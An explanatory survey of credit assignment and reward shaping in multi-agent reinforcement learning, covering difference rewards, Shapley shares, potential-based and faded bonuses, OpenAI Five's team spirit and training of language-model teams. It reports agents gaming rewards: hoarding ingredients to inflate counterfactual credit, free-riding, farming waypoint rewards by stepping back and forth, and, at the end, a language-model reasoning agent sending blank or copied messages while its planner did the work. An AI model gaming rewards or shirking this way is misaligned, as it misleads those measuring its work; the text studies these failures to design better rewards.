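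A difference reward makes learning easier. Suppose 50 pairs of agents play the work game, everyone works half the time, and R is the sum of all 50 results. By working, an agent adds 5 to R on average, but the total from the other 49 pairs varies with a standard deviation of about 25. With a difference reward, the agent gets 4 or 6 when it works and 0 when it doesn't, whatever the other pairs do.

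### Local rewards and the rover experiments

A *local reward* gives an agent credit for a result even if a teammate would have achieved it anyway. Suppose two rovers can each photograph one of two rocks, worth 10 and 4 to the team, and a second photograph of the same rock adds nothing. With local rewards, neither rover is idle, but they duplicate each other's work. Both photograph the better rock and get 10 each, while the team gets only 10 in total. With difference rewards, each rover gets 0 for that choice, because the team would have the photograph without its help. One of them does better by moving to the other rock for 4, and the team gets 14.

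Agogino and Tumer tested this with simulated rovers that gathered information about points of interest over 15 time steps. Closer observations were worth more, and only the closest rover's observation of each point counted. Each rover had its own population of ten small neural networks. An evolutionary algorithm repeatedly copied and altered one network, scored it over an episode and deleted the worst network in the population. They compared three scores: the team's result, a local reward that ignored the other rovers, and a difference reward.

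With ten rovers and fixed points, difference rewards did best by a wide margin. Local rewards beat the shared reward early on, since a rover could quickly learn to approach a point, but performance then stopped improving and the shared reward overtook them. Difference rewards also did best when points lost value each time a rover observed them, and when there were thirty rovers and thirty points placed at random each episode. Local rewards did especially badly in the crowded thirty-rover version, where rovers tended to head for valuable points that others were already observing.

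Agogino and Tumer report gains of up to 600% over the shared reward. The scores they plot for thirty rovers range only from about 1,100 to 1,450, so the final gain there was probably no more than a third. A later paper, *Efficient Reward Functions for Adaptive Multi-rover Systems*, reports gains of up to 400%, with a bigger advantage for more rovers or noisy sensors. Both findings fit the arithmetic of the 50 pairs, where the shared reward becomes harder to learn from as the team grows.

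### Shapley shares

Difference rewards may not add up to the team's result. In the work game, two workers get a total of 8 for a result of 10. *Shapley shares*, which always add up to the result, give each agent the amount it adds when it joins the team, averaged over every order in which the agents could join one at a time. When both agents work, the first to join adds 6 and the second adds 4, so each gets an average of 5.

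For n agents, where v(C) is what a group C achieves without the others, agent i's share is

Σ [|C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n!] × [v(C and i) − v(C)],

summed over every group C that leaves out agent i. *A Historical Interaction-Enhanced Shapley Policy Gradient Algorithm for Multi-Agent Credit Assignment* (2025) lists the properties that make these shares attractive: an agent that contributes nothing gets nothing, agents that contribute equally get equal shares, and the shares add up to the whole result.

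Marden and Wierman (2008), in *Distributed Welfare Games with Applications to Sensor Coverage*, study agents that choose where to work and divide what each place yields. One of their examples has two agents and two sites. The north site yields 6 if agent 1 is there, with or without agent 2, and 4 if agent 2 is there alone. The south site yields 5 with agent 1, 1 with agent 2 and 10 with both. Marden and Wierman give the team results and the equal shares. The other two columns follow from the definitions above, with agent 1's reward first:

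| Agent 1, agent 2 | Team result | Equal shares | Shapley shares | Difference rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **North, north** | 6 | 3, 3 | 4, 2 | 2, 0 |
| **North, south** | 7 | 6, 1 | 6, 1 | 6, 1 |
| **South, north** | 9 | 5, 4 | 5, 4 | 5, 4 |
| **South, south** | 10 | 5, 5 | 7, 3 | 9, 5 |

With equal shares, the agents never settle. If both are in the north, agent 1 moves south to get 5 instead of 3, and agent 2 follows to get 5 instead of 4. Agent 1 then returns north for 6, and agent 2 follows to get 3 instead of 1. Both are now in the north again, and the cycle repeats.

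With Shapley shares, the agents do eventually stop changing their choices. Marden and Wierman show that these shares create a potential game, in which a single quantity, the potential, rises whenever an agent changes its choice and gains from it. In the order of the table, the potential is 8, 7, 9 and 8. An agent moves only if its own share rises, so every move raises the potential, and with only four joint choices the moves must end.

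But the agents end with agent 1 in the south and agent 2 in the north, where the quantity peaks at 9. If agent 2 joined agent 1, the team's result would rise by 1 to its best value, 10. Agent 2's own share would fall from 4 to 3, however, because the move also makes agent 1 more productive and the Shapley rule gives agent 1 part of the gain. Under difference rewards, agent 2 gets the full gain, so it moves, and the only equilibrium has both agents in the south.

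In larger games, difference rewards can leave poor equilibria as well. When each further agent adds less than the one before, Marden and Wierman prove that any equilibrium under either rule gives the team at least half of the best possible result. Without some such assumption, there is no lower limit. Their simulation of 100 identical sensors watching 25 sectors did much better than one half. Each sensor got an equal share of its sector's value, which for identical sensors is the Shapley share, and they settled at 11.46 when the best possible was 12.81. (That is 89%, although the text gives 0.936.)

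Papers on learning also call Shapley shares stable in another sense, meaning that no group of agents could earn more by leaving the team. The *Historical Interaction-Enhanced* paper states this for *convex* games, where an agent adds at least as much to a larger group as to a smaller one. The work game isn't convex, because an agent adds 6 alone but only 4 when it joins a teammate. Each agent could earn 6 by itself, so shares that kept both from leaving would have to total at least 12, but the team makes only 10.

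Shapley shares also take a lot of computation because they depend on the value of every possible group of agents. Thirty agents form more than a billion groups, whereas difference rewards need only one counterfactual per agent. Shapley shares can be approximated by learning, but *An Axiomatic Framework for Reinforcement Learning in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) attributes the instability of existing Shapley algorithms to the many group values they must learn. It instead proposes learning the shares from the properties they should satisfy.

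### Whether difference rewards make the best equilibrium easier to reach

In the A/B game, the team gets 10 if both agents choose A, 7 if both choose B and 0 otherwise. Both conventions remain stable under difference rewards, because an agent that abandons B alone still lowers both the team's reward and its own by 7. *A Replicator Dynamics Analysis of Difference Evaluation Functions* (Colby and Tumer, 2015) examines whether difference rewards make agents more likely to learn to choose A.

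Colby and Tumer's model has two agents that choose actions at random, each with its own set of probabilities. After each round, an agent multiplies the probability of each action by that action's expected payoff and divides by its average payoff. The difference reward subtracts the average result over all the agent's own possible actions, given what its partner did, and then adds the largest number in the payoff table to keep every payoff positive. For a given partner, this adds the same positive amount K to the expected payoff of every action. The ranking of the actions by expected payoff therefore stays the same, and so do the equilibria, which Colby and Tumer also prove.

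Their main theorem covers the case where the action that belongs to the best equilibrium currently has an expected payoff below the agent's average. If no payoff is negative and the payoffs are not all the same, the agent will choose that action with a higher probability in the next round under difference rewards than under the shared reward. This is because adding K to both the action's payoff and the average brings their ratio closer to 1, so the action's probability falls more slowly.

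The choice between shared and difference rewards can decide which convention a team learns. Suppose agent 1 starts by choosing A 90% of the time and agent 2 only 5% of the time. Choosing A then gives agent 1 an expected payoff of 0.5, below its average of about 1.1. Under the shared reward, both agents choose A about 40% of the time after one round. That is just under the 41% at which A becomes the better choice, so they learn B. Under difference rewards, agent 1 chooses A 83% of the time after one round and agent 2 chooses it 11% of the time. After four rounds, these probabilities are 63% and 42%, both above 41%, and the agents go on to learn A.

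However, the basin grows because the agents change more slowly, not because they learn anything about their contributions. The proof works for any positive K, so a designer could get the same effect by adding a constant to everyone's payoff. The constant also slows an agent down when A is already doing well, as it did for agent 2 in the first round. If both agents start above 41%, or both below, the two rewards lead to the same convention. The theorem covers only one round, and Colby and Tumer rely on experiments for whole basins. Their longer paper, *Fitness Function Shaping in Multiagent Cooperative Coevolutionary Algorithms*, reports that difference rewards improved teams' performance by up to 50%, and by up to 75% with a further bias added to the scores.

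### When an agent can influence its own counterfactual

The alignment proof requires that agent i cannot change G(without i). In a task with several steps, it sometimes can.

Suppose a cook can leave the onions on a shared counter or move them to a shelf that only it can reach. If it leaves them, the kitchen earns 10 with this cook and 6 without it. If it moves them, the kitchen earns 9 with the cook and nothing without it. A program that computes the difference reward after the onions have moved gives the cook 9 − 0 = 9, compared with 10 − 6 = 4 if it leaves them. Moving the onions therefore raises the cook's reward by 5 and lowers the kitchen's earnings by 1.

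Simulating the whole episode without the cook avoids the problem. The kitchen earns 6 in that simulation whatever the real cook does, so moving the onions lowers the cook's reward from 4 to 3.

In *Potential-Based Difference Rewards for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Devlin, Yliniemi and colleagues (2014) derive the same warning from the theorem on potential-based shaping. The term −G(without i) is not potential-based, so it must change the equilibria in some task. This doesn't contradict Colby and Tumer, whose proof concerns a single joint decision.

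Devlin and colleagues combined the two methods in two ways. *Counterfactual as Potential* (CaP) keeps the full team reward and uses the counterfactual as the potential:

r_i = R + γΦ_i(s') − Φ_i(s), where Φ_i(s) = G(s without i).

It needs no advice from the designer, and it preserves the equilibria of the unshaped team. In the onion example, the cook would gain nothing over the episode by moving the onions, because the bonuses cancel. *Difference Rewards incorporating Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (DRiP) rewards each agent with D_i and adds a potential that the designer writes. DRiP preserves the equilibria of the game with difference rewards, including any that the difference rewards introduced.

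They first tested these on a beach with five sections and 100 agents. A section with x agents yields x·e^(−x/7), which is highest at x = 7. The best arrangement puts seven agents on each of four sections and the other 72 on the fifth, for a total of about 10.3. Spreading the agents evenly yields only about 5.7.

Some agents must stay in the crowded section, but local rewards encourage them to leave. An agent in the crowd of 72 gets almost nothing, but would get 2.55 by joining a section with seven agents. That move would lower the team's total by about 0.02. A difference reward would fall by the same amount, so the agent stays. In the single-move version, teams with local rewards did badly, those with the shared reward did better, and those with difference rewards did best.

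DRiP teams converged 23.8 times faster than teams with difference rewards alone on this one-move beach. But the potential gave each agent 10 points for being at an assigned section, and the assignments formed the best arrangement, so the agents had been given the answer. A potential that attracted agents to slightly overcrowded sections lowered the final result. CaP, which had no advice about where agents should go, beat the shared reward alone. Compared with the shared reward plus the hand-written potential, CaP did worse on the one-move beach and better when agents had five moves.

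The other task had four agents spread out from the center of a grid to observe four points near the corners. One point was worth 5 and the others 1, and only the best observation of each point counted. The potential was an agent's distance from the center. On a 100-by-100 grid where 5% of moves failed, adding this potential to difference rewards improved the team's result by 196%, and these teams did best of all. But that gain is over a weak baseline, since difference rewards alone did significantly worse there than local rewards, though the two had performed equally well on a 10-by-10 grid. Devlin and colleagues explain that agents on the grid seldom get in each other's way, so local rewards give a clear signal with little downside.

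### Estimating what would have happened

Computing a difference reward for agent i requires the value G would have had without that agent. If the designer has a formula for G, the program can calculate this value directly. *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients* (2020) does this when the reward function is known, and adds up the discounted difference rewards over the remaining steps. Without a formula, the program must rerun a simulator for each agent or learn an estimate. In *Local Approximation of Difference Evaluation Functions*, Colby, Duchow-Pressley and colleagues propose an estimate that each agent can make locally when the formula or the full state is unavailable.

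Estimating G(without i) brings back the problem of arbitrary bonuses. If the program overestimates it by e, agent i receives D_i − e, the correct difference reward plus a bonus of −e. This error can change the agent's incentives only if it varies with the agent's actions. In the work game with agent 1 working, the correct counterfactual for agent 2 is always 6. Suppose a learned estimate is 6 when agent 2 works and 1 when it does the side task. Agent 2 then gets 10 − 6 = 4 for working and 6 − 1 = 5 for doing the side task, just as it would with the side bonus of 5.

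Moghaddasi (2026) compared exact and learned counterfactuals in *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark*. In the benchmark, four hand crews, two bulldozers and two aircraft fight a randomly spreading fire on a 64-by-64 grid. The simulator can return to any moment and repeat it with the same random events. To compute an agent's difference reward, it repeats one step without that agent's suppression and measures how much more burns.

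The difference reward is much less noisy when both versions of a step use the same random events. In a test under earlier rules, using separate random events made its variance 934 times larger. Nearly half of the sampled rewards were then negative, even though suppression can never increase burning in this simulator.

Moghaddasi trained eight teams with each kind of reward and tested them on thirty new fires. The burn score is the average burning time over the map, up to a cap in each cell, so lower is better. In the version with changed rules, ground crews had to carry water and could also start firebreaks from burned ground:

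| Reward | Burn score | Burn score, changed rules |
|---|---|---|
| **Shared** | 26.6% | 21.2% |
| **Local, for suppression at or next to the fire** | 24.7% | 17.5% |
| **Difference, by replaying one step** | 20.9% | 11.3% |
| **Learned counterfactual credit** | 27.0% | Not reported |

Exact difference rewards outperformed shared and local rewards in all eight pairs of runs with matching random seeds, under both sets of rules. As in the beach example, the local reward credited agents for duplicated work and for suppression that saved nothing in that step.

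These difference rewards share the weakness of the onion example, because the program computes them from the current situation. An agent can prevent burning only while there is a fire, so in principle it could collect more reward by letting the fire last. The burn scores suggest this was not a serious problem in practice. The program also computes only one step ahead, so an agent gets no credit for the spread that a firebreak stops later.

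The learned version followed COMA, a widely used method from 2018. A network called a critic predicts the team's return for each of an agent's 20 possible actions. The agent's credit is the prediction for the action it took minus the average prediction for all 20, weighted by how often the agent would choose each. Moghaddasi checked four critics by playing out the alternative actions to the end of the episode. The critics predicted returns well, with R² (the share of variation explained) between 0.91 and 0.95, but the credit they assigned was 9 to 42 times too large.

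The size of the credit alone would do no harm, since the learning algorithm rescales it, but rescaling could not remove other errors. Each critic was checked in 64 cases. In 19 to 47 of them, all 20 actions led to equal returns in every replay, yet the critic still favored some actions, so its credit in those cases was in effect an arbitrary bonus. Each critic also ranked the actions almost identically for hand crews, bulldozers and aircraft, which can do quite different things.

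It is less clear that these errors caused the poor burn scores. In half the runs with learned credit, the policy had stopped changing because its values had passed a limit in the program. Without the limit, most policies kept learning, but the teams still scored 27.3%. Moghaddasi did not test whether any agent gained by leaving work to others.

Even an exact replay can miss part of an agent's contribution if it holds the teammates' later actions fixed. For example, a scout that reports a fire gets no credit if the replay deletes the report but still sends the crew to the right place. In *COSAC*, Deshmukh, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) study teams whose members act in a fixed order and see what earlier members did. To calculate an agent's credit, they subtract the result expected before it acts, which its action cannot affect. They let later teammates respond to the action, so the scout's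 credit includes the crew's response.

To avoid extra simulations, COSAC fits a model in which each agent's action adds a fixed amount to the result. This can misstate contributions when agents depend on each other. In the earlier example of the heavy table, two workers earn 10, one earns 2 and none earns 0. The first worker therefore adds 2 and the second adds 8, but if all four combinations appear equally often in the data, the best additive fit credits each with 5. A side bonus of 6 would then draw an agent away from work that adds 8 for the team, because its credit for that work is only 5. Deshmukh and colleagues prove that the bias in the credit depends on how badly the model fits and disappears when the fit is exact. They also add terms for pairs of agents, which would fit the table correctly. In tests on small decision problems with 16 agents, the squared error of COSAC's credit was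 30 times lower than that of a method that gives every agent the shared reward.

Other recent methods divide credit more finely. *Preference-Guided Cooperation in Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) estimates an agent's counterfactual credit separately for each objective, then combines the estimates into one number. Kapoor, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *Agent-Temporal Credit Assignment for Optimal Policy Preservation in Sparse Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, train a network to divide a final team reward among both agents and time steps. They prove that one class of these divisions is equivalent to potential-based shaping. The result applies to a trained network only if its divisions belong to that class.

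Difference rewards can also fail when a task needs several agents. If a task needs three and only one has arrived, the result is zero with or without that agent, so its difference reward gives it no reason to wait. If four have arrived, the task would succeed without any one of them, so each may get zero even though the task succeeds. Moghaddasi describes a 2016 method, D++, that calculates how the team's result would change if extra copies of an agent were present. A lone agent at the site can then get a reward for being one of the three that the task needs. But the result with the copies added depends on where the agent itself goes, so the alignment proof no longer applies. If its teammates never come, the agent may keep collecting the reward for waiting when the team needs it elsewhere.

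## Capping, fading, sharing and learning the bonuses

Many useful bonuses, such as three points for putting an onion in the pot, are not guaranteed to leave the equilibria unchanged. A designer who still wants to use such a bonus can cap its size, reduce it during training, share it among the agents, or have a program adjust it based on the team's performance.

### Limiting the size of a bonus

The equation for deviating shows how small a bonus has to be. Let π be an equilibrium of the team without bonuses, and suppose agent i alone switches to another policy, which turns π into π'. The agent gains nothing from the switch as long as

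B_i(π') − B_i(π) ≤ J(π) − J(π').

The left side is the extra bonus the agent collects, and the right side is what the team loses. If the condition holds for every agent and every switch, π is still an equilibrium after the designer adds the bonuses. In the work game, the team loses 4 points when one agent moves to the side task while its teammate works, so both agents working remains an equilibrium for any b up to 4. At exactly 4, the agent gets 10 either way, so a careful designer would keep b below 4.

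Such a cap keeps agents from leaving a good equilibrium to free-ride, but the bonus can still create a second, worse equilibrium. With the heavy table, both agents working remains an equilibrium up to b = 8, but neither working is also an equilibrium from b = 2. A cap doesn't rule out a poor convention either. In the A/B game, the bonus of 8 for choosing B was below the cap of 10, and the team still learned B.

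The cap applies to the total bonus an agent can collect in an episode, so small bonuses add up. With γ = 0.99, a bonus of 0.1 at each of 200 steps has a discounted total of about 8.7. A soup delivered after step 83 is worth less than that when discounted to the start of the episode. Some bonuses run out by themselves. The agents in *Adaptive Human-AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement* (2026) get 3 points for each onion they put in the pot. If a pot holds three onions, an agent can earn at most 9 points from it before someone takes the soup out.

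In a long task, the condition is hard to meet exactly, because some switches lose the team almost nothing. Delivering one soup a step later loses at most 0.2 points, so a cook that can collect a bonus of 0.3 in that step will gain by waiting. But if an agent's total bonus can't vary by more than w, the reply to its teammates that is best for the agent earns the team at most w less than the reply that is best for the team. This limit applies to one agent at a time, and several agents can do more damage together. With b = 7 for both agents in the work game, neither could add more than 6 points by returning to work alone, but the team had lost all 10.

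To set a cap in advance, a designer has to know how much each deviation would reduce the team's reward. A common alternative is to lower a bonus's weight until the bad behavior disappears. Forbes and colleagues point out that this generally doesn't guarantee that the best policies stay the same, and can make the bonus less useful.

### Fading a bonus to zero

Once a bonus has fallen to zero, the agents receive only R, so the original equilibria return and the incentive to free-ride is gone. Suppose both agents in the work game get a side-task bonus b that falls steadily from 7 to 0 over 700 episodes. For the first 100 episodes, b is above 6 and each agent does best by doing the side task. From episode 100 to 300, b is between 4 and 6, and an agent does best by working only if the other doesn't. After that, both do better by working. They have to try working again to discover this, so the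 bonus should reach zero while they are still exploring.

Fading the bonus doesn't undo a poor convention, as the A/B game showed when the team stayed at 7 after the bonus ended. Two idle agents can also stay idle after the bonus ends. If R is 10 when both work and 0 otherwise, an agent that returns to work alone still earns nothing, so neither has a reason to change.

Faded bonuses have been common in Overcooked since *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019). Its agents got bonuses for putting an onion in the pot, picking up a dish while a soup was cooking and picking up the soup. The bonuses fell linearly to zero. For agents that trained with copies of themselves, this took 2.5 million steps in four kitchen layouts and 3.5 million in the ring-shaped one. Agents that trained in groups of three had less time without bonuses in some layouts. For example, where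 the cooks had to hand ingredients to each other, the bonuses lasted for 7 million of the 8 million steps.

These agents could still become idle. In most layouts, agents that trained from the start with a competent model of a human player never learned to play well and left the model to collect the reward alone. The researchers solved this by training each agent with copies of itself first, then gradually replacing the copies with the human model. This wasn't needed in the layout where cooks must hand over ingredients, since an idle agent there earns nothing. A poor learning signal probably explains the idleness better than free-riding does, because the paper describes no penalty for effort and a beginner adds little when its partner already does the job well.

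Advice can fade in the same way. Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, gave their method for this the name policy invariant explicit shaping, or PIES. The agent learns Q(s, a), the value of each action, from the task reward alone. It separately learns A(s, a), the value of each action according to the advice, and then chooses the action with the highest

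Q(s, a) + ξA(s, a).

The weight ξ starts at 1 and falls by 1/C after each episode, so the advice influences the agent for C episodes. After that, the agent relies on Q, which never included the advice. In a grid of four squares, agents learned the shortest route even when the advice led them away from the goal. In a larger grid and a pole-balancing task, good advice sped up learning.

The best value of C depended on the quality of the advice. Behboudian and colleagues tried 5, 10, 20 and 50 in the small grid, and 5 worked best for bad advice and 50 for good advice. A designer who doesn't know whether the advice is good can't tell which value to use. *Bandit-Based Policy Invariant Explicit Shaping for Incorporating External Advice in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) likewise criticizes fixed schedules because they can waste training on bad advice and end too early when the advice is good.

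Behboudian and colleagues ran all their tests with a single agent. In a team, PIES prevents a lasting incentive to free-ride, but teammates still respond to what an agent does while it follows the advice. If advice rather than a bonus made agent 2 choose B for the first two rounds of the A/B game, agent 1 would see the same choices and the team would still end up at B.

### Sharing bonuses across the team

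OpenAI Five was a system of five neural networks that beat the world champions at Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five characters (heroes) fight each other. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes how its agents shared their rewards under a setting called *team spirit*, written τ. If ρ_i is agent i's individual reward and ρ̄ is the team's average, the agent learns from

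r_i = (1 − τ)ρ_i + τρ̄.

At τ = 0, each agent keeps its own reward, and at τ = 1, every agent gets the team's average reward. If agent i's reward is ρ_i = R + F_i, where R is the team reward and F_i is the agent's bonus, every agent still receives R in full, and only the bonuses are shared. In a team of two, an agent keeps 1 − τ/2 of its own bonus and gets τ/2 of its teammate's.

In the work game, both agents get 10 if they work. If only agent 2 has a bonus for the side task and it does that task while agent 1 works, the rewards are:

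| Agent 2's bonus | τ | Agent 1's reward | Agent 2's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| **5** | 0 | 6 | 11 |
| **5** | 0.4 | 7 | 10 |
| **5** | 1 | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| **9** | 1 | 10.5 | 10.5 |

At b = 5, agent 2 gets 11 − 2.5τ for the side task, so it does better by working once τ is above 0.4. For this agent, sharing has the same effect as a smaller bonus. With full sharing in a team of five, each agent keeps a fifth of its own bonus.

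Sharing also gives an agent a reason to help its teammates earn rewards. In the example of the two cooks, each got 4 points for a clean floor, but the one who swept lost 5 points in chopping bonuses. Sweeping therefore lowers the sweeper's individual reward by 1 and raises the other cook's by 4. With sharing, the sweeper's reward changes by −(1 − τ) + 1.5τ, so here too sweeping becomes worthwhile when τ is above 0.4.

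At τ = 1, the agents share one reward again, so none can gain at another's expense. But that reward is R plus the average bonus, so it can be highest for an outcome that doesn't maximize R. With a bonus of 9, both agents get 10.5 when agent 2 does the side task and 10 when both work, so both prefer the side-task outcome, where R is only 6.

Full sharing can also make a poor convention more attractive. In the A/B game, when only agent 2 had a bonus of 8 for choosing B, agent 1 still preferred the A convention, by 10 to 7. If they share the bonus equally, both get 11 at B and 10 at A, so agent 1 prefers B too. Agents that learn as in the earlier example still settle on B, though they first reach it in round four instead of round two.

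OpenAI Five's developers raised τ from 0.3 to 1.0 during training. They wanted agents to work for the whole team eventually, but a hero learns to fight or collect gold more easily when its reward depends mostly on its own actions. In a second training run, they began raising τ from 0.3 to 0.8 on day 13. They had planned to reach 1.0 there too, but the agents matched the first system's skill before then. In their tests of early training, agents improved fastest without sharing at the very start, and τ = 0.5 soon became the best setting. They expected 1.0 to be best later, but those tests didn't run long enough to check.

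One difficulty in the second run may have been related to sharing. Heroes drop an item called Divine Rapier when they die, and teammates or opponents can pick it up. The agents' skill fell once they began to use the item, while in a run without it their skill kept improving. The first system didn't have this problem, and its developers suggest this was because they had added the item after τ reached 1. They think the item made rewards too variable for the agents to predict well, but they didn't test whether more sharing would have helped.

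The agents also formed what looks like a poor convention, with all five heroes staying together on one of the map's three main paths. This brought more reward in the short term, but the heroes missed the resources on the other two paths. The developers assigned heroes to particular paths and penalized each one 0.15 for every second on the wrong path. In a later test, these assignments brought little benefit, so they may not have been necessary.

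*Improving International Climate Policy via Mutually Conditional Binding Commitments* (Heitzig, Oechssler and colleagues, 2023) used the same formula in the opposite direction. Its agents were countries that each offered to cut emissions by a certain amount if the others cut theirs enough. Early in training, each country received close to the average payoff of all countries instead of its own. The researchers then reduced sharing to zero and kept it there for the last third of training. They hoped this "temporary altruism" would lead the countries to a good equilibrium, where they would stay once they were selfish again.

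Heitzig and colleagues tried several schedules for temporary sharing, and none significantly improved the final rewards. The main text says that this and other changes tended to raise the countries' ambition, but countries sometimes cut emissions by more than was best for them. Heitzig and colleagues suspect the learning algorithm was at fault, because it struggled even with a simple game between two countries. It reached a total of about 1.47 in that game, compared with 1.442 without negotiation and a best possible total of 1.496, which a simpler learning rule had found. The failure is therefore only weak evidence against temporary sharing in general.

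### Learning the bonuses from the team's return

Instead of choosing a bonus by hand, a designer can let a program adjust it in an outer loop. Bahrpeyma describes this as a problem with two levels. At the lower level, the agents improve their policies using R plus the bonuses. At the upper level, the program changes the bonuses to increase the return from R alone. If θ stands for the agents' policies and η for the settings of the bonus, one round consists of

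θ' = θ + α∇_θ[shaped return], then η' = η + β∇_η J(θ').

The first step changes the policies in the direction that increases the shaped return. The second computes how a different bonus would have changed that step, and moves the bonus in the direction that would have increased J. The learning rates α and β set the sizes of the two steps.

Suppose agent 1 always works, and agent 2 works with probability q and gets a bonus b for the side task. Then J = 6 + 4q, and agent 2's own return is 6 + 4q + b(1 − q). Its policy step is q' = q + α(4 − b), so J(q') falls by 4α for each point added to b. With α = 0.1 and β = 0.5, the outer loop lowers b by 0.2 each round. If b starts at 5 and q at 0.9, q falls to 0.6 before b drops below 4, and q is back at 0.9 by the end of round eleven. If the program kept running, it would make b negative, which rewards agent 2 for working.

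An outer loop can correct a bonus that causes free-riding because the lost work lowers J. It is less reliable against a poor convention. In the ring-shaped kitchen, a program that evaluates only a few steps ahead would keep the bonus for walking anticlockwise. It would have to compare complete training runs to detect the harm.

LIIR, a method from 2019, learns a separate bonus for each agent through two-level optimization, with an outer loop that adjusts the bonuses. IRAT, from 2022, trains two policies for each agent instead of using an outer loop. One policy learns from the agent's individual rewards and the other from the team reward, and IRAT limits how far apart the two can move.

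Bahrpeyma looked for methods that adjust an added bonus by measured performance while keeping the best policies exactly the same, and found none. Of the 21 additive methods compared, six adjust the bonus by performance, but one of these has only a weaker formal guarantee and the other five have none. Bahrpeyma stresses that this finding covers only the reviewed methods and doesn't prove that the two properties are incompatible. A promising way to combine them is to have the program learn a potential instead of a bonus.

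*ARMS*, from May 2026, learns a reward by training a network to rank stretches of behavior in the same order as the original reward does, rather than by adjusting the reward to increase the team's return. The agents then learn from the network's reward alone. All agents share one network, which scores each agent's action based on what that agent sees.

*ARMS* includes a proof that the equilibria stay the same if, for every agent and any fixed policies of the others, the learned reward ranks all possible trajectories exactly as the original does. The proof assumes that the environment has no randomness and that the other agents' choices are predictable. A trained network can only approximate this ranking, and even a perfect ranking wouldn't prevent a team from learning a poor convention. For example, rewards of 10, 9.9 and 0 rank the outcomes of the A/B game in the same order as 10, 7 and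 0. But an agent would then choose A only if it thought its partner had at least a 0.50 probability of choosing A, instead of 0.41, so the team would be more likely to learn B.

In the experiments, agents moved around a grid with obstacles, and each got a new destination whenever it reached its current one. An agent earned 0.01 for each waypoint on its route, but received its accumulated reward only every 20 steps. With 16 agents that learned separately, the total waypoint reward was 1,213 without shaping, 1,307 with a potential based on distance and 2,156 with *ARMS*. When agents received the waypoint reward immediately, *ARMS* had no advantage. In a version with more exploration, teams of 32 agents had 45% fewer collisions on new maps with *ARMS* than without shaping. Each agent earned its own waypoint rewards, so the experiments didn't test the method on a team with a shared reward.

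### Reporting the return without bonuses

An agent's total reward can rise while the team does worse, as it does with the fully shared bonus of 9. With a fading bonus, the agent's reward can fall while the team improves. Suppose one cook puts all the onions in the pot and gets 3 points for each, so it earns 29 points per delivered soup, 9 of them from the bonus. If the bonus fades to zero while the team improves from four soups to five, the cook's reward falls from 116 to 100. Researchers therefore have to report R separately to show whether the team has improved.

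OpenAI Five's shaped reward did not reflect one real improvement. One of the developers found that setting 128 of the network's learned parameters to zero made it win about 55% of games against the unchanged version. Both versions earned about the same shaped reward, which the developers think is why training had never produced this change.

Sometimes R doesn't measure what the designer wants. In the *ARMS* experiments with little exploration, agents collected high waypoint rewards by stepping back and forth. The 16 agents with the total of 2,156 together reached only about one destination every two episodes, judging by a policy with a typical reward. With more exploration, this rose to about eight per episode. The paper gives these figures only for *ARMS*, so we can't tell whether agents without shaping reached more or fewer destinations.

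OpenAI Five's developers also trained a version without bonuses, rewarding it only for winning or losing. It learned much more slowly but still reached a skill rating of 155, compared with about 100 for a program with hand-written rules. If a designer has used R to choose among bonuses, the final comparison should use new training runs, because the winning bonus may have scored well partly by luck.

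## Free-riding and bonuses in teams of language models

Most teams of language models learn from a reward as simple as OpenAI Five's win-or-lose version, such as 1 if the team's final answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. Each agent is a language model whose prompt describes its role. One agent may plan while another calculates, or one may search for documents while another writes the answer. The agents coordinate by reading each other's messages.

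### One reward and often one set of weights

A common training method is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The team attempts the same question several times, and each attempt gets an *advantage*, which is its reward minus the average reward across the attempts, divided by the standard deviation of those rewards. If two attempts in four succeed, the successes have an advantage of +1 and the failures −1. Training then makes the text of the successful attempts more likely and that of the failed ones less likely. In the simplest version, every message in an attempt gets the same advantage, whichever agent wrote it.

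The agents may also share their weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves. *UnityMAS-O* (2026), a training framework, lets a designer use one model for all roles, one for each group of related roles, or a separate model for each role. If all roles use one model, the agents differ only in their prompts and the other text they have received.

Shared weights complicate the idea of free-riding. A Nash equilibrium depends on what one agent gains by changing only its own policy, but a change to shared weights can affect every agent. If the model learns separate behavior for each role from the prompts, each role follows its own reward, much as it would with separate weights. In the work game, agent 2 then still learns to do the side task when only agent 2 gets a bonus of 5.

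Now suppose that the model ignores the role prompts and works with the same probability p in both roles. By working, an agent adds 6 − 2p to R on average (6 if its teammate is idle, 4 if not), and agent 2 also gives up its bonus of 5. Training combines the two roles' incentives, so the overall push towards working is

(6 − 2p) + (6 − 2p − 5) = 7 − 4p.

This is positive for every p, so both agents learn to work and the bonus does no harm. The bonus would have to exceed 8, instead of 4, to draw them away from full effort. If both roles have the bonus of 5, the push is 2 − 4p, and the model settles at the mixed equilibrium, p = 1/2, with an expected R of 5.5. Real models probably fall between these extremes, because they respond to role prompts but what they learn in one role also affects their behavior in another.

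Shared weights can also leave some roles poorly trained. Zeng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Multi-Agent RL Improve LLM Workflows?*, trained 36 small teams on math and programming, giving every role the same outcome reward. Their training formula averages over the tokens (word fragments) in each message, so a token in a 50-token verdict counts 100 times as much as one in a 5,000-token solution. In teams with shared weights, roles that wrote short verdicts had more than an equal share of influence on training, and the roles that solved the problems learned slowly. When Zeng and colleagues corrected this imbalance, these teams learned as fast as teams with separate weights.

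The shared reward also reinforced some wrong answers. When three agents answered separately and a fourth chose the final answer, an agent with a wrong answer was still rewarded if the final answer was right. Zeng and colleagues tried scoring each of the three agents on its own answer. The three agents were still less accurate than a model trained alone, so the shared reward explained only part of the gap.

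### A reasoning agent that left the work to its planner

ReMA, a 2025 method from Wan and colleagues, trains a planner and a reasoning agent that take turns on a math problem. The planner sets goals and monitors progress, and the reasoning agent is supposed to do the calculations. The two agents share weights and a single outcome reward. In *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) found that the reasoning agent often sent blank messages or repeated what the planner had written, leaving the planner to do almost all of the reasoning.

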